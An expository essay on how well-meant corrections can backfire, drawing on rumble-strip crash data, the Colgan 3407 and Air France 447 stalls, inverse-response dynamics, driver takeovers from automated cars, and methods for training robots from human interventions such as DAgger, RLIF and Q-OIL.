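Overcorrection could also make up a larger share of crashes on roads with strips even if strips never cause it, because the study includes only fatal crashes. Suppose that drivers overcorrected in 25 of 100 such crashes on a road without strips and never steered back in the other 75. If strips woke enough drivers to prevent 34 of the 75 and had no effect on the other crashes, 66 would remain, and the overcorrection share would rise from 25 to 38 percent with no additional overcorrections. A reduction of about a third is realistic, since a Michigan study that Spainhour and Mishra cite found that grooves milled into the shoulder cut run-off-road crashes by 39 percent. The Florida figures are a reason to study how drivers react to strips, but not to remove them.

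### Pulling up in a stall

A wing behaves much like a tyre. Raising the nose increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and this increases lift up to a critical angle. Beyond that, air stops flowing smoothly over the top of the wing, and raising the nose further reduces lift. This is an aerodynamic stall, and it can happen while the engines are running perfectly.

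Pulling back on the controls almost always corrects a sinking aircraft, but in a stall it deepens the loss of lift. The pilot has to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is already falling, to bring the angle of attack back below the critical value.

Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, crashed while approaching Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing everyone on board. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) found that the aircraft was not close to stalling when its stall warning came on. The crew had set a switch for icy conditions, which made the warning come on at a speed about 15 knots higher than usual. But the first officer had left out the word "icing" when requesting landing speeds, so the crew got a target of 118 knots instead of 138. The stick shaker, which rattles the controls to warn of a stall, came on as the aircraft slowed through 131 knots.

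Within a second of the autopilot disconnecting, the captain pulled back on the control column with a force that reached 37 pounds. Figures in the NTSB report show how that pull caused the stall. The stick shaker had activated 20 to 22 knots above the speed at which the wing would have stalled in steady flight, which was about 110 knots. The pull raised the load on the wings to 1.4 times the aircraft's weight. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load, so it rose to about 130 knots, and the aircraft had slowed to 125.

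Then a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward to lower the nose, activated three times. The captain pulled against it with 41 pounds of force, then 90, then 160. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which increased the stall speed further.

Instinct may not be the whole explanation. Both pilots had seen a NASA training video about a different emergency, a tail stall caused by ice, in which the pilot should pull back and reduce the flaps, much as they did. But the NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately attempting this recovery, because he had never practised it and none of the symptoms in the video had appeared before the stick shaker came on. It judged his inputs "consistent with startle and confusion". He had practised recovering from an approaching stall many times, but never when surprised or with the autopilot disconnecting.

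Less than a month later, another Colgan crew approaching Burlington, Vermont, made a similar mistake with the same switch. When the stick shaker came on, the captain lowered the nose and added power, and the warning stopped in less than five seconds. The reflex to pull back is therefore avoidable. But she was already flying by hand, so she did not have to take over from an autopilot when the warning began.

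### An alarm that stopped when the pilot pulled up

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the Airbus A330 climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

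The BEA, the French accident investigator, considered in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the co-pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. A pilot who believed that would sensibly raise the nose and reduce power. A message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Pilots also wrongly associated buffet, the shaking of an aircraft near a stall, with excessive speed.

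Other cues added to the confusion. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared, then came back by itself with a nose-up command. That command may have led the co-pilot towards a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, though he could also have remembered that angle from the stall procedure for take-off. Another alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began, so the crew may not have noticed the stall warning. Crews in earlier incidents with unreliable airspeed had mostly dismissed stall warnings as irrelevant.

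Later the stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switched the warning off, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, so the correct action set off the alarm. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently responded by pulling up, which silenced it. The BEA doubted that the crew could have recovered by then, so this fault may not have decided the outcome. But it shows that an instrument can make a correction appear to have the opposite effect, even when the aircraft responds normally.

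Responsibility for the crash is still in dispute. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). According to the trade outlet Airways, the court cited known risks, including icing of the speed probes and inadequate pilot training. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court.

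### When the right correction looks wrong at first

Some systems respond correctly in the end but start by moving the wrong way. Control engineers call this an inverse response. A simple example is a system at rest at 0 that someone wants to move to 1. They change the input at time 0 and hold it there, and the output follows

y(t) = 1 − exp(−t) − 2t exp(−t)

The output falls to about −0.21 at t = 0.5, gets back to zero at about t = 1.26 and then rises towards 1. Splitting the formula in two shows why:

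y(t) = [1 − (1 + t) exp(−t)] − t exp(−t)

The part in brackets is the lasting effect, which rises to 1 but starts slowly. The last term is a temporary effect in the opposite direction, which starts quickly and then fades. Early on, the temporary effect is larger.

Suppose the person sees an output of −0.21 at t = 0.5, concludes that they pushed the wrong way, and reverses the input from +1 to −1. From then on, the output is y(t) − 2y(t − 0.5).

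| Time | Output if the person waits | Output if they reverse at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 0.93 | −0.85 |

At time 1, the reversal looks like a success because the output has jumped to 0.32. If the person had waited, it would still be below zero. The mistake becomes obvious only after about t = 2.2, when the output drops below zero on its way to −1. Someone who judges each correction by its first effect would wrongly learn that reversing works.

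Stronger corrections don't help either. If a controller sets the input to K times the remaining error, the system is stable only when K is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each attempt to speed up the output produces a larger movement in the wrong direction, and the oscillation grows.

The water level in a steam boiler can at first move in the wrong direction. The water is full of steam bubbles, which take up space. When an operator adds cooler water, some bubbles collapse and the level drops, even though the boiler now contains more water. The level rises only later. When the plant suddenly draws more steam, the pressure falls, the bubbles expand and the level rises while the boiler is losing water. An operator who watches only the level may then cut the supply just when the boiler needs more. Many plants therefore also measure how much water enters and how much steam leaves, which shows whether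 the boiler is filling or emptying before the level does.

Motorcyclists deal with an inverse response at every bend. To turn left at speed, a rider first steers briefly right. The tyres move right from under the rider, the motorcycle leans left, and the rider can then steer left and hold the turn. Steering left from the start would tip the motorcycle right, out of the bend. This is also called countersteering, but the rider uses it to begin a turn, while a car driver uses it to stop a slide. *The Physics of Motorcycles and Fast Bicycles* (2016) reproduces the initial opposite movement in a mathematical model when the rider applies a brief torque.

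People can learn to handle an inverse response, as motorcyclists routinely do. They practise several times on every ride and see the final result of each turn within seconds.

### Testing a new system

A designer can look for misleading dynamics before anyone has to correct the system in an emergency. Five tests cover the cases above. It is safest to start testing in a simulator or on a scale model.

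1. Change one input slightly, hold it, and record the result until it settles. If the first movement is opposite to the final one, the system has an inverse response. The recording also shows how long people should wait before judging a correction.

2. Repeat the test from several starting states, including some beyond the normal limits. Each time, divide the change in the settled result by the change in the input. A ratio that shrinks towards zero is a sign of saturation, as in a tyre, and a ratio that changes sign means that the usual correction has started to do harm, as in a stalled wing. If the result never settles, compare how fast it changes with and without the input.

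3. Apply two corrections together. Braking and steering may each work alone and fail in combination because they compete for the same grip.

4. Follow a recovery through to the end, and note when the person has to remove the correction. Countersteer is dangerous if the driver holds it after the tail has come back. Check also for inputs that do nothing for a while and then take effect all at once, as at the edge of the asphalt.

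5. Replay what the operator would see and hear during a recovery that is known to work. Any alarm that starts, or any reading that gets worse, could persuade them to abandon it.

A simulator built from records of normal operation may be wrong in the abnormal states that matter. The simulated conditions also have to match the real ones. The Air France co-pilots had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where an aircraft has more margin before the stall warning than it does at cruising height. They also knew the warning was coming. Some trials with people should therefore introduce the problem unannounced.

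## People taking over from automated driving

The captain of Flight 3407 and the co-pilot of Flight 447 each had to take over from an autopilot just as the aircraft became hard to fly. Drivers of partly automated cars can face the same situation. Unlike someone who has been steering all along, a driver who takes over may not know where the other cars are, have a feel for how the car is responding, or have chosen the manoeuvre it is making.

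Sometimes the car signals the driver to take over, usually with a tone and a few seconds' notice, because it has reached the limit of what it can handle. Other times the driver takes over without being prompted. A requested takeover is necessary, so it should be judged by how well the driver carries it out. An unrequested takeover may interrupt a car that was driving well, so the decision to step in can itself be a mistake.

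### The cost of looking away

*Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* (Happee, Gold and colleagues, 2017) combined two experiments in a moving-base simulator. People travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h until a blocked lane appeared five or seven seconds ahead. Some had been driving by hand, and others had been doing a memory or visual task while the car drove itself. The researchers analysed 243 evasive manoeuvres, 77 in manual driving and 166 after automation.

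After automation, drivers first braked or steered 0.64 seconds later, in which time the car covers about 21 metres. They then steered and braked somewhat harder. Their lowest time to collision, the time left before impact if the car kept its speed and path, was 0.89 seconds shorter. But they steered about as precisely, clearing the obstacle by a similar average distance and overshooting the new lane by similar amounts. The difference in how hard they steered was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the late start.

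Four manoeuvres after automation ended in a collision, compared with none in manual driving, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Two of the four drivers had already stopped short of the obstacle and then had trouble pulling out around it; the simulated car had no reverse gear. The near misses are better evidence of added risk. After automation, drivers more often came within a second of a collision (p = 0.02) and more often passed within 25 centimetres of the obstacle (p = 0.042).

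Each repetition cut the response time by 0.16 seconds, so three repetitions removed most of the delay that automation had added. But most of these drivers faced four similar emergencies about seven minutes apart, which is practice nobody gets on the road.

Takeover times vary widely with the situation. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reports study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Louw et al. (2017) found that late avoidance predicted collisions but slow takeovers did not. The drivers who crashed began avoiding the obstacle with less than about 3.3 seconds to impact. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second and then hesitates may therefore be worse off than one who takes three seconds and brakes with time to spare. Designers should measure how much time is left before impact when effective avoidance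 begins.

### Hands that expect a different car

A driver who has watched the road throughout can still misjudge the steering. The same movement of the wheel turns a car more or less sharply depending on its speed, which may have changed considerably since the driver last steered.

Holly Russell and colleagues at Stanford tested this with 22 drivers on a track (*Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior*, Stanford University article, 2016). The drivers steered along a straight and through a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four normal runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 for ten runs, then restored it for six more.

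Turning the steering wheel 30 degrees turns the front wheels 2 degrees at a steering ratio of 15:1 and 15 degrees at 2:1, so the car responds 7.5 times as strongly. In the simplest model of a car, sideways acceleration for a given wheel angle rises with the square of speed, so the change has the same effect as speeding up from 40 km/h to about 110. Drivers who kept moving the steering wheel as before would multiply the gain of the feedback loop by 7.5, far more than the gain margin pilots usually have.

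The researchers warned the drivers about the change and let them try the steering on the straight. Their steering in the lane change was still markedly different, and they wobbled the wheel to correct for turning it too much or too little. When the normal ratio came back, they turned the wheel too little, an after-effect like the one people show when a machine stops pushing their arm. Nobody missed a turn, and few real handovers would involve so large a change. But a dashboard message is unlikely to be enough, because these drivers knew what had changed and still had to learn the new ratio by steering.

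### Stepping in unasked

Many unrequested takeovers have nothing to do with danger. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded the reason aloud. The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

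| Reason | Share of interventions, weighting drivers equally |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system was not built to handle, such as red lights | 27.7% |
| Wrong data, such as a missed car ahead | 12.3% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% |

The most common preference concerned speed on straight roads, and about 85 percent of those interventions were to go faster than the legal limit. Preferences also varied between drivers, and six drivers accounted for more than 80 percent of the cases in which someone delayed slowing down for a lower limit. Without the drivers' spoken reasons, it would often have been hard to tell whether they had pressed a pedal out of impatience or because the car had made a mistake.

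Expertise does not stop people from taking over unnecessarily. For *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) recruited 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute to ride in a simulated car with conditional automation, or Level 3, which lets drivers look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. In each of 12 scenarios, the car had to pass a vehicle parked on a two-lane street. The participants took over in 57 of 276 overtakings, not knowing that the car could handle every scenario by itself.

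Participants stepped in 8 times out of 92 when the opposite lane was clear, 15 times when oncoming cars were close, and 34 times when an oncoming car was far away. The automated car would have stopped and waited for the distant car to pass, but participants worried that it had not detected it. They also disagreed about what the automated car was doing wrong. Some thought it was keeping too far from the parked vehicle, while others thought it was getting too close.

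In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) found a similar mismatch when a car that cannot continue brings itself to a stop. Across four studies, drivers intervened mainly because they would have chosen a different manoeuvre. Telling drivers what the car has detected and what it is about to do could prevent some of these takeovers, but it probably wouldn't deter a driver who understands the plan and dislikes it.

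### Interrupting a manoeuvre

In a swerve, a car accelerates sideways and then accelerates the opposite way to stop its sideways motion. Suppose a car moves over by one 3.5-metre lane, accelerating at 3.5 m/s² for one second in each direction. After the first second it has moved only 1.75 metres, but it is travelling sideways at 3.5 metres a second. If a startled driver takes over at that moment and straightens the wheel, the second acceleration never happens, and the car keeps drifting sideways by a full lane every second.

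*Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2022) used a driving simulator to study what happened when a driver's intervention ended a manoeuvre the car was making to avoid a collision. Intervening lowered the risk of a collision when no vehicle was alongside but raised it when one was, for example because the driver steered towards it. The same correction can therefore help or harm, depending on traffic the driver may not have checked.

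The follow-up, *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023), looked at emergency steering. Many drivers intervened, and those who did so when the sideways control force was particularly high tended to increase the risk. Two possible reasons are the swerve arithmetic and a tyre that is already using most of its grip. Homma and colleagues concluded that a car should sometimes block the driver's input. But in a related study, *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre* (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024), 7 of 10 drivers disliked a car that did this when nothing was alongside.

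*Do you trust me?* (2023), a test-track experiment by Virginia Tech and Ford, is the best evidence that people may not take over from the car. Its 36 participants first spent about two hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself for much of the way while an experimenter in the back seat steered. On the track, the car was following another at about 45 mph when the lead vehicle braked or swerved to reveal a cardboard box. The participants' car then braked or swerved at about 0.3 g to avoid it.

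Only two people took over, and both did so safely and without overreacting. One steered round the box and stopped. The other pressed the brake during a swerve but did not steer until the car had finished changing lanes. Inattention does not explain why the rest held back, because 22 of the 34 people with usable video were looking ahead when the manoeuvre began.

This result is more persuasive than those from simulator studies that told drivers to intervene, because the car was real and people were free to choose whether to take over. But two interventions among 36 people are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent, and two safe takeovers can't show that takeovers are generally safe. The participants also knew that someone in the back seat had a second set of controls.

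*Do you trust me?* contrasts its result with a simulator study by Becker and colleagues, in which 15.7 to 25.5 percent of drivers intervened during critical braking, sometimes causing collisions. In the simulator, the car began to brake at most 0.31 seconds behind the other vehicle, compared with about 1.5 seconds from the box at Virginia Tech. Most likely, people tolerate moderate manoeuvres and intervene when one feels extreme. If so, interventions will be rare overall but concentrated in the moments when they are most dangerous. Testing this directly would require repeating the track experiment at higher forces, which would be hard to do safely.

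### What happens on real roads

The largest recent set of road data comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot was only recording while the manufacturer's own system drove. The drivers are probably keener on the technology than most. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206.

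In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Because of the arithmetic of braking, this doesn't imply that drivers usually make things worse.

Let s be the gap in metres and c the closing speed in metres per second, so that the time to collision is s ÷ c. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the driver avoids hitting it by braking harder than c² ÷ (2s). The time to collision starts to rise only when the braking exceeds c² ÷ s, which is twice as hard. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, these thresholds are about 1.7 and 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² will match the speed of the vehicle ahead with five metres to spare. But for nearly three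 seconds after braking starts, the time to collision falls, from 3 seconds to about 2.2, before it rises. So an adequate takeover like this one would count among the 78.5 percent.

Drivers often seem to have had good reason to step in. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then compared it with what the assisted car had been doing beforehand. The more the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead beyond what the model predicted, the more likely a takeover became. They also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 97 of them (13 percent), the recorded signals missed the vehicle ahead, detected it late or didn't match the video.

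In 65.6 percent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second. Anyone who treats the logged switch-off as the start of the correction will therefore attribute some of the driver's actions to the machine.

Five seconds can also be too short a window to capture a crash. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experimental takeover in which the driver collided with a car approaching from behind in the adjacent lane, 9.4 seconds after taking control.

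### Replaying the drive without the takeover

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used simulation to estimate what its cars would have done without a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which the company applied to disengagements, meaning any time the automated driving switched off.

1. Start the simulation with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. Feed the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day, and simulate where the car would have gone.
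2. Check whether that path ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved to avoid the car, and check again.
4. If they still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step matters because other people were reacting to what the human driver did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The operator takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. In a replay without the takeover, the automated car slows and the recorded car behind appears to run into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. Another Waymo paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), says that understanding these reactions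 correctly is critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened.

The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo counted 47 contacts, however slight. Of these, 18 were real and 29 came from simulating what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In 27 of the 29, the operator avoided the contact. In the other two, a real contact occurred, but the simulated one was worse, so Waymo counted that instead. None of the 47 was likely to cause severe injury, but three real and five simulated contacts were violent enough to set off an airbag.

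More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Waymo says only a tiny fraction of disengagements had to do with safety, so this figure doesn't show that the operators were usually wrong to step in. Sorting takeovers by both what happened and what would probably have happened without them helps show where they help and where they harm.

| | Car alone would have hit something | Car alone would have hit nothing |
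|---|---|---|
| **Contact after the takeover** | Compare the severity | The takeover did harm |
| **No contact after the takeover** | The takeover helped | No difference in contacts |

Waymo's 27 avoided contacts belong in the lower left. The published counts do not include a separate figure for takeovers that caused a contact, which belong in the upper right. Anyone studying harmful corrections would need that figure most.

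Several assumptions could bias the counts. Waymo applies its model of human reactions only when the first check finds an overlap, so the model can remove a contact from the count but never add one. If a driver behind braked because the operator's takeover caught their attention, the replay would keep that helpful braking, even though it might not have happened without the takeover.

The model also gives a single response to each situation. If a following driver would avoid a collision nine times out of ten, a model that always has them brake in time would miss about ten collisions in a hundred such cases. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted driver could turn a harmless replay into a crash, and suggest using probabilities instead. A single response can also predict too many collisions. In one of the most serious simulated contacts, a car was coming the wrong way at night,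 and Waymo assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react at all.

Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness, so their 27 successes do not predict how an ordinary owner would do. The 6.1 million miles are also too few to measure how often severe crashes happen.

A simulation of a car sliding on an empty icy road may not need to model other drivers, but its tyres have to behave correctly at the limit of grip. Waymo uses closed-course tests to check, for example, that its simulated car brakes like the real one. A team studying skids would need the same check on ice. Since nobody knows the exact friction under a car that has already crashed, it would also make sense to replay each takeover with several plausible friction values. If the takeover helps at some values and does harm at others, the team should record the result as unknown.

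## Copying corrections or judging them by their results

A car that learns from its drivers will collect far more takeovers than anyone can replay, so its designers have to decide in advance how to handle each one in training.

Suppose that on the icy bend, the machine's odd manoeuvre (steering away from the bend with some power on) ends the slide safely 70 times in 100, and turning into the bend, as the driver does, works 20 times in 100. Neither the driver nor the designers know these rates at the start. Training can copy the driver's action, penalise whatever the car was doing when the driver stepped in, or treat the driver's action as a suggestion to test and keep only if the results are good.

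### Copying the driver

A policy that copies recordings of an expert will sooner or later make a small mistake. That puts it in a situation the expert never got into, where it has nothing to copy and makes more mistakes. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's own situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. At one error per thousand steps, that is up to 10 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

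Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to match.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The policy now learns what to do after its own mistakes, and its cost has a limit:

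cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the copying error in the situations DAgger collects, and u is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over from there. Better copying shrinks ε, but the expert's own cost stays in the formula. A car that copied the driver perfectly would recover from 20 slides in 100, down from 70. The guarantee is also weak on ice because, as Ross and colleagues explain, u stays small when the expert can quickly recover from the policy's mistakes, and this driver can't end a slide.

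In DAgger, experts show how they would steer while the policy does some or all of the driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this makes their steering worse, because people steer by feedback, and a wheel that responds to them only some of the time feels as if it has a lag. *HG-DAgger* cites pilot-induced oscillation as a warning. Its method lets the person take the wheel when they judge the situation unsafe, and records only what they do until they hand it back. On a simulated road with parked cars to avoid, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, measured by how often the car left the road or hit something.

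A footnote in the paper warns against using HG-DAgger where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger. The driver on ice may react at once but still not meet this condition, because they have misread the danger.

HG-DAgger also measures "doubt" by training several networks and checking how much their actions differ. The actions tend to differ where data are scarce. This would be a poor safeguard on the bend, because after a thousand drivers had turned left, the networks would all turn left too, and the doubt would be low.

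Versions of copying are still in use. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator wears a headset that shows where a robot arm is about to move over the next 1.5 seconds. The operator can then take over before an error happens, and training favours the person's motion over the one they rejected. With five correction episodes per condition, average success across the tests was 70.3 percent, against 44.0 percent for HG-DAgger. With a larger pretrained model, the averages were 76.9 and 57.8 percent.

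On ice, a preview of the planned steering would only confirm the driver's fear, so a useful preview would have to show the path the car would follow.

### Penalising what the car was doing

People often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver has noticed a real problem, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake late and hard. RLIF instead uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to avoid takeovers, with a reward of −1 for the step just before a human takes over and 0 for every other step. Since the penalty also counts against the steps that led up to it, the car can learn to slow down earlier.

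That could help on the icy bend even though the driver is wrong, because a car that arrives more slowly may not slide. But once it is sliding, the penalty discourages the recovery manoeuvre. Suppose drivers take over in 90 slides out of 100 when the car steers away from the bend, and in 10 out of 100 when it turns in as they expect. The average penalties are −0.9 and −0.1. Because the calculation leaves out success rates, training favours turning in, which works 20 times in 100.

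RLIF therefore depends on people stepping in at the right times. Luo and colleagues tested how much this timing matters with simulated experts that acted on one policy and used a separate estimate of value to decide when to step in. In one test, the expert scored only about 20 at making a two-legged robot walk, on a scale where a reference expert scored 100.

| Method and timing of interventions | Final score |
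|---|---|
| RLIF, good judge of when to step in | 102.9 |
| RLIF, poor judge | 33.6 |
| RLIF, random timing | 19.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 11.9 |

A person who performs a task badly can teach a robot to do it much better than they could, if they judge well. But the driver on ice uses the same internal model to steer and to judge the car's steering, so the belief that makes them turn left also makes the car's recovery look like a mistake.

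With a real operator, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. This is a favourable case for the method because someone watching can usually see when the peg misses.

Accurately predicting a takeover also doesn't show whether it was the right response. Wang and Fitzgerald trained one of their models on the assumption that a person's opinion of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until they step in. It predicted the time left before a takeover with an average error of about a second. A similar model might predict very well that drivers will grab the wheel on ice, but that wouldn't show whether they should.

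### Trying the correction out

Teegavarapu and colleagues based their method, Q-OIL, on what they had learned from their eight participants, who all had some experience controlling robots remotely. The 24 training runs, one per person on each of three tasks, produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

Every participant tended to intervene when progress stalled, but this tendency predicts individual interventions only weakly. On data held back for testing, a rule based on recent progress caught 61 percent of interventions, and 17.5 percent of its predictions were right. A rule based on how bad the robot's latest action was did worse, at 45 and 11 percent.

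To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to estimate how many steps remained to the goal. On average, the goal was 1.91 times as far away after an action from a human demonstration as after the best available action, and 3.16 times as far away after a correction. In 30.1 percent of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from success than it had started. Even so, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, which makes corrections worth trying but not reliable enough to copy without checking.

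Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the reward for every step a person controls. The bonus makes the person's actions look slightly better than they have so far proved to be, so the policy tries similar actions more often. The ordinary reward for completing the task then shows whether those actions work. As the robot improves, people step in less, so steps with the bonus make up a smaller share of the data and have less influence.

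The bonus is hard to confine to the actions it is meant to reward. Q-OIL relies on a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. The critic learns partly from its own estimate for the next step, so value spreads backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. A bonus would spread in the same way, raising the estimated value of the moves that got the robot into trouble and made the person step in.

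In most of the experiments the bonus was 0.025 per step, and each step into the future counted for 1 percent less. A chain of 50 corrected steps would then look worth about 0.99, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards different targets:

task critic: reward + γ × task critic's estimate for the next step

optimistic critic: reward + bonus + γ × task critic's estimate for the next step

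The discount factor γ is 0.99 here. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but that critic gets its estimate of future reward from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The optimistic critic can therefore rate a corrected action at most 0.025 above its expected results, however long the takeover lasts. When Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, success stayed steady with two critics but fell at the higher values with one.

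On the icy bend, the task critic's estimates would eventually be about 0.20 for the driver's turn and about 0.70 for the car's manoeuvre. The bonus raises the value of the driver's turn to only 0.225, so the car goes back to its own manoeuvre. A bonus of 0.5 would make the two values equal.

Two features of Q-OIL could still let the driver's mistake persist. The bonus fades only if people stop stepping in, and drivers may go on grabbing the wheel as long as the car keeps steering away from the bend. Q-OIL also has an imitation term, with a fixed weight of about 0.1, that pushes the policy towards the recorded corrections whether or not they worked. Unlike the bonus, this weight doesn't fade. The researchers kept the term because it made learning faster and less erratic on a longer task. They also tested Q-OIL without it, and anyone working with dynamics that mislead people should do the same.

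### How much better it does, and on what

Four people then supervised two simulated tasks under six learning methods, including HG-DAgger, RLIF and Q-OIL without its imitation term. Q-OIL outperformed every method from earlier work and needed fewer interventions. It was also tested on a real robot arm that placed a pen in a bowl, undid a shirt button and inserted a peg. There, its success rate was 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the alternatives, and it required almost 30 percent less human effort. One person supervised all three of those tasks.

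The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained models that controlled two robot arms, and compared it with a combination of ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation. When the robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the other method in none. When it had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

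These results support using Q-OIL when corrections are noisy, but they are much weaker evidence for using it when corrections are consistently wrong. In one experiment, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of simulated corrections, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were worst. But even the worst corrections came from policies that completed the task on their own 42 to 58 percent of the time. HG-DAgger was competitive when corrections were perfect, so copying corrections is reasonable when the people giving them are experts.

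The study's tasks also matter, because none of them resembles a stalled wing or a sliding tyre. When a person pushes a robot arm left, it goes left, and a robot that drops a pen can often pick it up again.

The suboptimality scores may also be too high for some corrections, which were alternative solutions rather than errors. The reference policy may have had little experience of those alternatives, in which case its value estimates for them could be too low. The figure of 3.16 probably reflects both real mistakes and good ideas whose value was underestimated.

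*OHP-RL*, by Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, uses a critic more directly. Whenever a person intervenes, the system stores their action together with the one they rejected. Training pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a strength that depends on A, the critic's value for the person's action minus its value for what the policy would do now:

strength = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−A))

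For the driver's turn, A is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50 and the strength is 0.38. If the two values were swapped, so that the driver had the better manoeuvre, the strength would be 0.62. The method therefore reduces the influence of a bad correction but doesn't remove it. If values run from 0 to 1, the target strength can't fall below 0.27, even when the correction always fails and the alternative always works. The ordinary reinforcement learning that runs alongside has to outweigh this remaining influence.

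OHP-RL seems to manage this on robot arms. When Mo and colleagues trained a robot to push a ball, it succeeded in 70 percent of tests with OHP-RL, 46 percent with SiLRI, the next best method, and 26 percent with HG-DAgger. They also tested cruder corrections while the robot was learning to move a sandbag, by having people simply move the arm away from danger. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 percent, and SiLRI's fell from 66 to 30 percent.

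### When everybody makes the same mistake

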